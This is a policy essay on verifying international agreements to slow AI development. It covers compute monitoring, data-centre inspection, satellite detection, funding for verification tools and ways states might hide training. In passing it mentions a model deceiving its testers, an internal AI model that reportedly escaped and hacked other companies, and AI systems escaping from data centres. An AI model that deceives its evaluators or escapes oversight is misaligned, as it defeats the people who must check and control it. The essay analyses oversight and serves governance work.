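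A government can pass the first laws without verifying a foreign rival's conduct, because it can inspect companies on its own territory. This avoids the ordering problem at first, but the problem returns as soon as the laws begin to hurt those companies. An American company that has stopped a training run will want to know whether its Chinese competitor has stopped too, and American inspectors cannot find out. ControlAI's plan addresses this in its second phase. If that phase came late, the national bans would depend on unilateral restraint and on whatever intelligence agencies could find out.

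The 20-year target also leaves much more time for verification than Plan A does. A verification system that took five years to build would use a quarter of it. But that time is available only if the leading countries pass the bans before one of their companies builds superintelligence, and the 20-year plan offers no technical substitute if a country refuses to pass them.

In 2025 ControlAI followed it with the *Direct Institutional Plan*, a campaign to brief lawmakers and other public figures and persuade them to support such bans. ControlAI has shifted its emphasis and now puts most of its effort into creating political demand for the bans. If that works, the people building verification tools would also have a customer.

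### One data centre under two rules

A hypothetical data centre has 100,000 chips. Each uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so the site draws 140 megawatts when it is busy. The owner wants to divert 1,000 chips to a forbidden training run, which needs 1.4 megawatts. The numbers are illustrative.

The bluntest rule would require every AI chip on the site to be off, leaving only the 1 megawatt used by lights, pumps and offices. If the owner started the secret run, power use would jump to 2.4 megawatts, and a basic electricity meter would show this within minutes. Inspectors would also have to check for generators and hidden cables, but they wouldn't need to know anything about AI.

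A finer rule lets the data centre serve customers with approved models. Its power use then varies between 80 and 140 megawatts with daily demand, so an extra 1.4 megawatts doesn't stand out. The owner can avoid even that increase by diverting the 1,000 chips from serving customers. To catch the same cheating, the verifier has to find out what the chips are calculating, which requires taps, sensors and recomputation checks that engineers are still developing.

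The blunt rule is expensive, though. If each chip earns $2 an hour, the data centre makes $4.8 million a day, or about $1.75 billion a year. Keeping that one site off while engineers spend two years finishing the tools would cost $3.5 billion. Kokotajlo's estimate for all the verification hardware was in the single-digit billions. Governments that think they might need a halt therefore have a strong reason to develop the tools beforehand.

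The signing model from earlier shows when a state should accept the blunt rule anyway. The state's rival tries to cheat with probability 0.3, and the state loses 100 if the cheating goes undetected. If both sides comply, a fine-grained rule is worth 10 to the state, but a halt is worth only 6 because the state also loses useful AI services.

| Agreement | Value if both comply | Chance of detecting a breach in time | Value of signing |
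|---|---|---|---|
| Fine rule, tools not ready | 10 | 0.5 | −8 |
| Halt, with inspectors and meters | 6 | 0.9 | +1.2 |
| Fine rule, tools ready | 10 | 0.9 | +4 |

The state would most prefer the fine rule with working tools. If it can't have that yet, it should sign the halt now and loosen it later. But the halt is not worth signing if its value to the state falls below about 4.3. A government that expects enormous benefits from AI might therefore have nothing it wanted to sign until the tools were ready.

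Some rules fall in between. Plan A's first stage stops training but keeps customers connected. Dean and Larsen, who helped write the plan, went further in November 2026 by proposing to move compute away from research that makes models more capable. Even with a complete log of a company's work, somebody would have to decide which research counts as improving capabilities. A new method for making a model follow instructions, for example, might improve both its safety and its usefulness. Better taps would not settle disputes over what counts, and a rule that avoids them may be worth having even when the tools are good.

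### Objections about algorithms, inspectors and conduct

Many critics of Plan A accept that chips can be counted but doubt that counting them is enough. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers would probably find a much more efficient way to train AI, making it possible to build superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted governments to restrict the publication and teaching of advanced methods, as they do with some military technology. If he is right, superintelligence could be built outside the data centres that Plan A would monitor.

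The authors replied that their plan already includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. They were open to stricter limits if there were political will for them, but worried that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another participant asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials, working inside each other's laboratories, both learned of an extremely efficient algorithm that each government could then use in secret. The commenter conceded that this would still be very bad, and said that the main benefit of secrecy would be delay.

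The most important factual question in this dispute is probably how much a hidden project could achieve with few chips. If most algorithmic progress depends on experiments with large amounts of compute, Plan A's order is reasonable, because controlling chips also slows that progress. But if a small group can make the decisive discovery without such experiments, no roadmap based on data centres can give much assurance for long, and MIRI's more drastic limits on research seem less excessive.

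Another worry is that Plan A allows too much compute. *Additional research for Plan A* reports Tom Davidson's criticism that the plan piles up "dry tinder", meaning chips that the rules keep away from advanced research but that companies could quickly redirect if the rules broke down. In the scenario, the world has more than 200 times as much compute in 2034 as in 2029. In reply, the author suggests exploring a version that limits compute instead of algorithms, and accepts that this version would be easier to enforce.

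Plan A includes a way to punish a collapse of the deal. China would build new data centres in Canada and the United States would build some in Mongolia, where the rival could easily attack them. Hamamoto explains that if the deal failed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy them first. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. This threat could deter an open break with the agreement but would do much less about a hidden project, and the arrangement comes years after the first signature.

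The plan also depends on countries admitting inspectors. In Plan C, one of the scenario's alternatives to Plan A, negotiations fail because China insists on checking American compliance itself and the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. Plan A avoids this failure because American leaders agree to let them in. Alexander says openly that the exercise assumes America makes only good choices and other countries behave realistically. The comparison suggests that Plan A's riskiest early step is getting permission for inspectors to enter, which no device can replace.

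In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that supposedly trustless verification still requires trust, that many of the systems Plan A needs do not yet exist, and that the plan leaves the bargain between the two countries unsolved. He has a point about trust. Alexander describes a trustless deal as one that is impossible to cheat, yet a few paragraphs later he allows for 1.5 per cent of the chips going missing. The plan's actual claim is only that each side could tolerate the amount of cheating it failed to detect.

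Other critics say that Plan A checks chips but not the conduct of decision-makers. In a forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one of them argued that the people in charge can explain away evidence of danger. For example, even if monitors in Shanghai and Texas work perfectly and show that a new model has deceived its testers, an official who wants to release the model can call the result a fluke. The critic proposed adding a standard of behaviour for these decision-makers.

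The plan's transparency is a partial answer. If nearly all research is public, rival companies and outside scientists can see the same result and object, so the official can't conceal it, but they can't make her act on it. A behavioural standard would have the same weakness unless somebody could enforce it, and it would be harder to check than a chip count. It would be sensible for the treaty text to specify, before signature, which test results automatically stop a training run and who decides disputed cases. This would need no new technology, so none of the three plans has to wait for its tools to do it.

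| | AI Futures Project's Plan A | MIRI's draft treaty | ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First rule** | No new training; finished models keep running | No large training runs; limits on dangerous research | National bans on superintelligence and some routes to it; licences for powerful AI |
| **Checkable before signature** | Little, but monitoring devices should be nearly ready | Chip locations and large training runs, using inspectors and existing methods | Companies' conduct at home; no foreign checks for the first laws |
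| **Built afterwards** | Chip register, retrofitted data centres, then checks on permitted training | Monitored sites for chips; later, less intrusive tools | International institutions to hold the national limits together |
| **Time for building** | One to two years for the devices, by Alexander's account; retrofits during 2029 | No wait for new technology; time to move chips and train inspectors | No separate period for tools; 20 years is the target for preventing superintelligence |
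| **If the tools are late** | Rely on inspectors or switch data centres off; extend the training pause | Keep the halt, with more intrusive inspections | National bans continue without dependable checks on rivals |

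## Who will pay for verification tools before a treaty exists?

Plan A needs monitoring devices that are almost ready when governments sign, and better devices would make MIRI's halt less intrusive. Hardly anyone is building them. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) wrote that barely 50 people in the world worked on technical AI verification, even by an optimistic measure. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Milton counts about 15 full-time engineers on fewer than a dozen projects. He estimates that technical research on verifying international agreements has cost less than £15 million so far, and possibly only £5 million to £10 million.

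Milton runs Amodo, the firm building the tap-and-recompute pilot, and admits that he is "talking our own book". IFP's report thanks him for his comments, so the two estimates may not be independent. His upper figure for all the funding AI verification has ever received is about $20 million. In 1959, the American panel proposed spending $18 million a year on seismology, which is roughly $200 million a year in today's money. Even if Milton's figure is five times too low, the field's total funding would equal only about six months of the panel's proposed spending.

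IFP puts the price of a rack-scale AI system at over $3 million, so £15 million would buy about six racks and leave almost nothing for salaries.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, initiated the 2026 workshop in Berkeley. Participants from companies, think tanks, universities and non-profits mostly agreed on a first system that combines add-on devices with a sealed cluster, but two shortages came up, money and talent. A network tap for a treaty needs people who know data-centre networking, programmable chips and cryptography, and few know all three. Engineers who build hardware for high-frequency trading have some of the right experience, but they already have well-paid jobs.

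A wider group of researchers could probably help. *AViD Workshop 2026*, held alongside a computer security conference, covered how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about an AI system without unrestricted access to it. Such evidence is useful for ordinary audits as well as treaties.

### An appeal from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people could understand or control. They said that society might need more time, but that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development.

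The signers wanted the means to slow development later and took no position on whether to use them now. A columnist in Deseret News (2026) overstated their request, describing it as a call to slow development until people can make sure the models are controllable.

The list grew from 1,134 names on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, to 1,376 by mid-August, at least a quarter of them anonymous. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a count from the first evening that compares signatures with each company's staff on LinkedIn:

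| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8 per cent |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3 per cent |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9 per cent |

Most employees did not sign, though an unusually large share of the signers were senior. Zvi noticed that Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously absent.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. Neither company promised money in the statements Zvi quotes.

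Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter understates the danger. He thinks a signer could use "emerging risks" to mean human extinction while a reader takes it to mean models that break out of test environments. He also thinks the security measures the letter mentions would be useless once AI was rapidly improving itself. Zvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous but considers this a strength, because people who disagree about the danger could all sign. He is probably right about this for verification, because an engineer can start on a network tap without first deciding how likely extinction is. The size of the danger does, however, affect how much anyone should spend.

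The Next Web reports a blunter objection from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. These people work for the companies in question, he wrote, and "They could just stop." The letter already explains that a company that stopped alone would fall behind. But that doesn't explain why the companies have spent so little on the tools, since paying for verification research would not slow a company's work on its models at all. Anthropic has done some of this research itself, on FlashProve, yet if Milton's total is anywhere near correct, the industry's contribution has been very small. If each of the letter's 1,376 signers had given $15,000, they would have raised $20.6 million, about as much as the field had ever spent.

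There are better reasons for the government to lead. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. IFP adds that the government may be needed to get rival companies to collaborate closely, and that it knows better than they do which claims a future agreement might have to cover. One OpenAI signer also mentioned antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree among themselves. These reasons support having the government coordinate the work, but the companies could still pay for a good part of it.

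### Washington's response

The day after the letter appeared, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Axios also reported him saying that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. A week later, Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers were criticising its strategy as ad hoc.

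This was a partial shift for an administration that, according to The Next Web, had argued that international AI governance would weaken the United States against China. But private talks with companies do little to help people who are building verification tools. A small firm in Sheffield can't design a device around requirements it hasn't seen, and a Chinese laboratory is even less likely to see them. By 1 December, David (in Somerville) was still writing that the technical tools were not ready to deploy.

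### The Institute for Progress programme, part by part

The US programme that IFP proposed in August is useful because it divides the problem into things a government could order. IFP wants policies that would be worth having even if automated AI research turned out to be fairly safe, and it isn't asking anyone to slow down. It warns that without better verification, pacing could become a euphemism for pausing.

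The AI Verification Consortium would be a partnership with industry led by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. It would decide which claims need checking and by when, make grants to technical teams and track whether the tools were on schedule. This would address the funding loop by making someone responsible for finding the money. It would also address the specification loop by setting the priorities that builders like Amodo have been asking companies and governments to name.

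IFP thinks philanthropists could start the consortium without the government, though it would prefer the government to be involved from the start. It recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, but that would cover all of the centre's work, including testing new models.

AI companies and cloud providers would donate chips for shared testbeds, and the consortium would give research teams direct access to them. Teams could tamper with the equipment or even break it, which a commercial data centre would not allow. Testbeds would ease the funding loop, because teams would not each have to buy a rack. They would address only the easier half of the access loop, which is practice at home.

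A funder could offer small prizes for solving well-defined problems. IFP suggests one for identifying what kind of work a data centre is doing from its power use and similar readings, and another for making cryptographic proofs about AI work much faster. It notes that the readings may be easy to interpret when nobody is hiding anything, so the data-centre prize should go to methods that still work when someone deliberately disguises the activity. The law already allows federal agencies to run prizes with private money.

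Prizes have a precedent in the ZPrize competitions, which paid out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography and produced average speed gains of between 2.3 and 11.3 times, with a gain of up to 150 times in one category. But industry paid for those prizes because it already wanted faster proofs. Many network-tap teams would have no reason to enter besides the prize money. If ten equally good teams each spend $500,000 competing for a $2 million prize, each can expect to win $200,000, so entering loses money on average. With four teams, each would break even on average. Prizes are cheap for the funder because the losers pay for their own work, but few people in a field with 15 full-time engineers can afford to do that.

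The adversarial contest described earlier, in which mock agreements stand in for the missing treaty text, would avoid this problem because teams would get research budgets and hardware in advance. Participants might be companies or national AI institutes. Judges would first look for weaknesses on paper, then give each selected team a cluster drawing less than a megawatt, which is at most about 700 chips at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier.

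The sample agreements vary a lot in difficulty. One allows teams to run finished models but not to train new ones. Another forbids using a particular set of model weights, and a third forbids questions about making viruses more dangerous. The hardest allows reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, only if its purpose is to make a model safer. IFP suspects that nobody could verify that rule even in principle. It would be much better to find this out in a contest than after a treaty had come into force.

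The contest helps the specification loop more than any other part of the programme does, and it also tests the tools against people who are paid to cheat. It can't reproduce a real adversary, because contestants won't blackmail a technician or sabotage a chip before delivery, as a foreign intelligence service might. IFP says that no mock competition can match what the strongest states would attempt.

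The consortium would build a complete pilot of a verifiable data centre, probably after several smaller attempts, because components that pass their tests separately may not work together at a reasonable cost. American intelligence agencies would try to defeat it. IFP gives no price, but it cites estimates from the research organisation RAND for a different kind of facility, built to protect model weights from theft. RAND estimates $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million for an enterprise-scale version. If a verifiable data centre cost about the same, even the proof of concept would cost roughly twice what the whole field has spent so far.

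IFP wants these to be two separate buildings. Verification equipment gives attackers, including any AI system trying to escape from inside, more to attack, so a data centre designed for maximum openness to inspectors will be somewhat less secure. A pilot would show governments how this trade-off works in practice and give them something to show a Chinese delegation, if they were willing to invite one.

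One option is for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to pay for complete prototypes, as its predecessor did for seismology under Project Vela, and for the National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund the underlying science. The NSF has already allocated $1.5 billion over ten years to X-Labs, a programme for research that universities and companies struggle to do alone, so Congress would not have to approve new money. One per cent of that would be $15 million, about three-quarters of everything the field has spent. Funding through these agencies is the most direct way to break the funding loop, and a sensible first step for an official who cannot wait for a consortium.

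| Part | Funding loop | Specification loop | Access loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Grants, and someone responsible for raising money | Names the claims to check and the deadlines | Advises diplomats |
| Testbeds | Donated hardware | Little effect | Practice sites at home |
| Small prizes | Money for winners only | Works only where the goal is already clear | Little effect |
| Adversarial contest | Research budgets and clusters | Mock agreements stand in for a treaty | Foreign institutes might take part |
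| Pilot data centre | Pays for integration | Produces a reference design and a real cost | A site that foreign officials could visit |
| DARPA and NSF | Public research money | DARPA would have to choose what to prototype | No effect |

The right-hand column is the weak one, and an American programme could make it worse. IFP admits in a footnote that US government involvement may reduce other countries' confidence in the technology, but it decided that speed matters more. That seems right for early research, when China has hardly anything to object to. Putting speed first is riskier for a finished device, since Chinese officials would have to accept equipment that American intelligence agencies had spent years learning to defeat. Publishing the designs would help, because Chinese engineers could then copy a device, look for faults and build their own. All the ZPrize submissions were open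 source, and the same rule could apply here.

### Could Britain go first?

Milton wants the United Kingdom to take the lead through its AI Security Institute (AISI). He argues that verification suffers from the bystander effect, where many people call for the tools but few are willing to be the first to build them. AISI already tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and he says it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing.

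Under his plan, AISI would first review existing pilots and try to disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model, which would cost little more than staff time. It would then ask AI companies what they most want verified, award grants, form its own verification team and host experiments with other governments in 2027. He suggests running tests at the national supercomputers and in the government's AI Growth Zones, which are areas set aside for data centres. Britain set a precedent between 1988 and 1990, when it staged mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets.

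Milton thinks a £10 million project would immediately put Britain in front. That is plausible, since so few projects have more than five full-time staff, but leading such a small field doesn't guarantee a useful product. He also expects verification to bring Britain diplomatic influence and perhaps a new industry, with equipment in every AI data centre in the world. That industry would depend on governments requiring the equipment, which they don't currently do.

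The project might be worth paying for even without an industry. In the earlier investment model, adequate tools have an expected benefit of $5 billion to the world. If Britain's share of that benefit matched its share of world output, about 3 per cent, it would receive $150 million. A £10 million project costs about $13 million, so it would break even if it raised the chance of having the tools in time by nine percentage points. A good project in a field of 15 engineers might do that. The estimate depends on invented numbers, but it suggests that a medium-sized country needn't wait for the United States.

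China might also find British equipment easier to accept than American equipment, but only a little, because Britain is a close American ally and Milton's plan relies on Britain's cybersecurity agency. Britain's mock inspections were limited in the same way as IFP's contest, because the inspectors and the inspected were on the same side.

### Cloud customers

Verification tools could have commercial buyers as well as a treaty body. A company that pays for answers from an expensive AI model may want proof that the provider hasn't secretly substituted a cheaper one. Milton lists this among the uses of verification technology, and several people in the Berkeley part of the field hope that commercial customers will pay for some of the work.

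Customers can already check whether a cloud provider is running the real version of some models. Kimi's Vendor Verifier, a tool for the Chinese Kimi models, lets a customer compare a provider's output with that of the real model. This works because the weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and see what it should produce. Nobody outside Anthropic can do this with Claude. When the weights are secret, the customer needs proof from the hardware or from a third party that both the customer and the provider trust.

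Suppose a customer spends $1 million a year and suspects that 5 per cent of its questions go to a model worth half the price. If it is right, it is losing $25,000 a year, so it should pay no more than 2.5 per cent of its bill for such a proof, even if the guarantee is perfect. Zero-knowledge proofs of AI work have mostly been far too slow and expensive for that, although FlashProve is a sign of progress. Random testing is a cheaper alternative. If 5 per cent of answers come from the lesser model and a test question reliably exposes a substitution, 59 random tests give the customer a 95 per cent chance of catching the provider.

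There is a market for verification tools, but most buyers want light, cheap checks. A hospital or bank that sends confidential data to a cloud provider would pay more, because its main concern is privacy. Chipmakers already sell confidential computing to such customers, and IFP wants much stronger versions of it.

IFP judges verification too far from the market for industry to manage alone, while Milton is more optimistic, but they are mostly talking about different products. A cloud customer buys proof about its own answers, whereas a treaty verifier needs to account for every chip in the building, including those no customer is using. IFP also qualifies its view, saying that industry cannot do it without coordination from the consortium and government. It suggests small-business research grants for startups whose products might sell later. Even so, if commercial demand were strong enough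 to produce treaty tools, more than 15 engineers would probably be working on them.

### Export controls and the location of chips

The US government has its own reason to know where AI chips are, because smugglers get around its restrictions on selling the most advanced ones to China. The Chip Security Act would require AI chips to support location checks that protect the owner's privacy. It was still a bill in August, when IFP urged Congress to pass it. IFP also wants the Commerce Department to keep a register of who buys American chips.

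Political support may have grown since then. In November, Kahn (2026) expected a spy scandal surrounding Nvidia to strengthen supporters of tighter chip export controls (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang might hang on as CEO*). Chipmakers could also benefit from location checks, because the government might allow more sales to friendly countries if it could tell that the chips stayed there.

Location verification would put equipment on more chips than any other possible civilian use, and a register of those chips would help a treaty verifier estimate undeclared compute. But a chip's location is a small part of what a treaty verifier would need to know. The White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time of IFP's report, on advanced Nvidia chips rented through a cloud service in Thailand. If so, a location check would have correctly placed the chips in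 Thailand without revealing who was using them.

Export enforcement can also tolerate more failure than treaty verification can. Suppose smugglers try to move 100,000 chips and location checks stop 90 per cent of them. That would be a success for export enforcement, but the remaining 10,000 chips would still be several times the few thousand that Baker and colleagues count as large-scale.

American officials would be using the technology to keep chips out of China, and then asking China to accept a version of it as a neutral tool for cooperation. Chinese engineers would have good reason to look for a hidden off switch. A separate, jointly designed device with no role in export controls would probably be easier to agree on, but it would not already be on millions of chips.

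### Safety audits at home

Domestic regulators are the remaining large group of potential customers, but they currently ask mainly for documents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. According to IFP, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that one of its internal models had broken out and hacked other companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report such incidents within 72 hours.

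A company can satisfy rules like these by writing honest reports, without installing any devices. Independent checking is still uncommon. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose, and proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund independent evaluators.

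If legislators adopted something like that, auditors would soon want to know whether the model they tested was the one the company was running. That would create demand for some of the same tools that a treaty would need. The demand might stay modest, because domestic auditors can rely on the courts. IFP thinks governments could probably enforce limits on their own companies today by threatening legal action, without any new technology. An engineer who lies to a regulator in California can go to prison, which reduces the need for a device that makes lying impossible.

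AI companies might also buy tools to check each other. IFP's example is an agreement not to train frontier models on data about making viruses more dangerous. Each company would want to check that its rivals were complying, without seeing the rest of their training data. This is close to the treaty problem, with trade secrets in place of military ones, and it could give the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* a practical reason to fund the work. The companies could start with one narrow promise like this and learn a lot from trying to check it.

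### Would these tools stop a hostile state?

The tools sold to these customers probably wouldn't be good enough for a treaty. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a technical post on LessWrong, sets the standard for the hardest treaty case, in which the prover and the verifier are enemy states with the best cyberattack abilities in the world. The system must make cheating either very likely to be caught or too small to matter, and it must not make the monitored data centre easier to break into.

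Ordinary customers don't need that, because within a country the government normally sides with the customer or the auditor, while under a treaty it may side with the party that is cheating.

| Buyer | Likely cheat | Useful for a treaty | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer | Provider cutting costs | Methods for proving or rerunning an answer | An account of what all the other chips did |
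| Export enforcement | Smuggler | Chip registers and location checks | Evidence of what the chips compute; keys that a state can't extract |
| Domestic auditor | Company acting alone | Trained auditors, legal procedures, model tests | Checks that work when the government helps the cheat |
| Rival AI company | Competitor | Checks that protect trade secrets | Protection against a foreign intelligence service |

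Selling simple network devices commercially is valuable preparation for a treaty. Companies that sell a million of them will already have factories, suppliers and experienced engineers when a treaty comes along. Criminals will have attacked the devices, and customers will have complained about the cost. Harack and colleagues expect near-term research and development to reduce both the cost of later agreements and the security worries about them, and commercial experience could help.

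But a vendor will stop improving a product when its customers stop paying for improvements. Suppose the commercial version of a tool costs $60 million to develop and earns $90 million, so the vendor builds it. Making it strong enough to resist a state costs another $140 million, which brings the total to the $200 million assumed earlier. The vendor won't do this extra work, because the expected revenue from a treaty is still $5 million. Commercial demand has cut the public bill from $200 million to $140 million, but a government or a philanthropist still has to pay the remainder.

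The saving also depends on whether engineers can strengthen the commercial design. A cloud customer will usually accept a statement with the chipmaker's digital signature. If the whole product relies on that signature, a better enclosure or a longer key will not make it acceptable to Chinese inspectors, who would still have to trust Nvidia. Public funders would therefore do well to get involved while companies are still choosing their designs, and to pay for versions that let each side check the result on its own hardware.

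## What can one country do on its own?

A government that builds verification tools still needs a rival willing to use them. In the meantime, it can watch the rival's data centres from outside, open its own data centres to inspection, or limit its own AI development and hope the rival follows. The first two options create verification capacity, meaning the tested tools, trained people, legal access and institutions needed to check an agreement. Limiting development mainly shows the rival what the government would like.

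### Watching without permission

Large AI data centres are hard to hide from satellites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group finds them for its public database. The chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside the building or onto the roof. Rows of backup generators stand beside the building, with a substation nearby. Together, these features distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory.

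Epoch AI then counts the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers inside can use:

computer power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies. At a Google site in Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

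Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI concluded that the first building was running by June 2025, partly because coloured streaks in a satellite image showed that cooling fans were turning. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with an estimated 170 megawatts of computer power and chips equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s.

Satellite images show much less about what a data centre is doing. A trained imagery analyst concludes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that ordinary photographs are better for following construction than later activity. Pictures of the foundations may show how many rows of computers the owner plans to install, but the outside changes little once the roof is on. Scher and Thiergart note that a working data centre may stay at a fairly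 constant temperature all day, so infrared images can help show that a site is in use. But the fans at Horinger would run whether the chips were answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Epoch AI often can't even find out which company is renting the chips.

Small sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe how the visible signs disappear as a data centre shrinks:

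| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. This is a single test with few small sites, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. If agencies can't, the gap is serious, because at the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about three days.

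Those estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. The state could build underground, although geophysical sensors can sometimes detect the construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the sea as another hiding place, but it is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater site large enough to train a frontier model.

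Governments can also count chips instead of looking for buildings. Analysts can estimate how many chips have been made and subtract those whose owners they know. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough and very loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Analysts may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

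Sales records would narrow the gap. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even secret government programmes will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Customs records provide another check, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that combines them with domestic production figures. Electricity records can reveal a large, steady load, but a foreign government usually needs the utility's cooperation or a spy to get them. Human sources may be the best hope for finding small sites, although such sites have fewer employees who might talk.

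The Institute for Progress wants US intelligence agencies to develop these methods before there is a deal, for two reasons. First, checks at declared data centres mean little if the other side could have a large undeclared one. Second, if AI advances quickly, governments or companies might strike a deal before the cooperative tools are ready. Intelligence agencies would then probably have to do much of the work of certifying compliance, which the institute compares to the way they track nuclear material in support of the IAEA.

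As a stopgap, unilateral monitoring would work much better for a full shutdown than for a limited slowdown. If the two sides agreed to switch off their large AI data centres, satellites could show whether the fans had stopped and the buildings had cooled. If they agreed to stop training but kept serving customers, the buildings would look almost the same as before, and intelligence agencies would have to recruit an employee or break into the computers to find out what the chips were doing.

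Even officials who never expect a treaty have reasons to find out how many AI chips China has, just as the US government wanted to know about Soviet nuclear tests. This is a great advantage of monitoring by one country, because it largely removes the funding loop for finding large data centres. Governments still need evidence that other countries will believe, and an agency may be unable to publish what it knows without exposing a source. Commercial satellite photographs help because anybody can buy one and check.

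### Opening one's own data centres

A government could publish a list of its large AI data centres, with their locations, chip counts and power use, without asking its rival to do the same. The rival could compare the list with its own satellite images. Outsiders already catch companies this way. In April 2025, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, although the Federation of American Scientists reports that the company's permits covered only 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones.

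Honest declarations would also help the rival monitor data centres from outside. Epoch AI once estimated that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin used 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Correct figures for a few sites would help analysts find such errors. American seismologists had to wait until 1988 for comparable data on Soviet explosions, but a government can publish figures for its data centres at any time.

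Publishing a list of data centres doesn't prove that the list is complete, though. If the United States declared 200, China would still have to look for undeclared ones.

The government could go further by fitting one of its own data centres with network taps, sensors and a sealed cluster for recomputation, then inviting foreign engineers to try to defeat them. This would ease the access loop, because a rival's engineers could test the equipment without their own government having to open its facilities. It would also show which parts of the installation are hardest.

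It need not be expensive. At the earlier illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, 1,000 chips would cost about $17.5 million a year. That is close to Milton's upper estimate of all the funding AI verification has ever received, but it is very little for a government.

The main drawback is the risk of exposing secrets. Cankaya explains that the evidence his proposed system captures contains business secrets and customer data, and can show when and on which hardware each piece of AI work ran. For physical inspections, Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a facility's design, in this case to make sure that a data centre has no hidden rooms for extra chips. The owner would have to show inspectors the building's layout, which could also help a saboteur.

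A demonstration site could avoid most of this risk by using invented questions and models whose weights are already public. The guests would learn about the verification equipment, including its weaknesses, but nothing about a company's newest model. The site would be useful for showing both sides whether the method works, but it would prove very little about what the host was doing elsewhere, since a host that wanted to cheat would use a different building.

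A rival invited to inspect a data centre might still refuse to come. In July 1985, President Reagan invited Soviet experts to bring their own instruments to Nevada and measure an American nuclear test. The Soviet government, which wanted testing to stop, declined. A rival could refuse for the same reason if accepting seemed to endorse what the host was building.

### Holding back first

At almost the same time as Reagan's invitation, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that his country would stop testing nuclear weapons. The moratorium began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and Gorbachev offered to continue it if the United States stopped too. He extended it several times. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in the meantime, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

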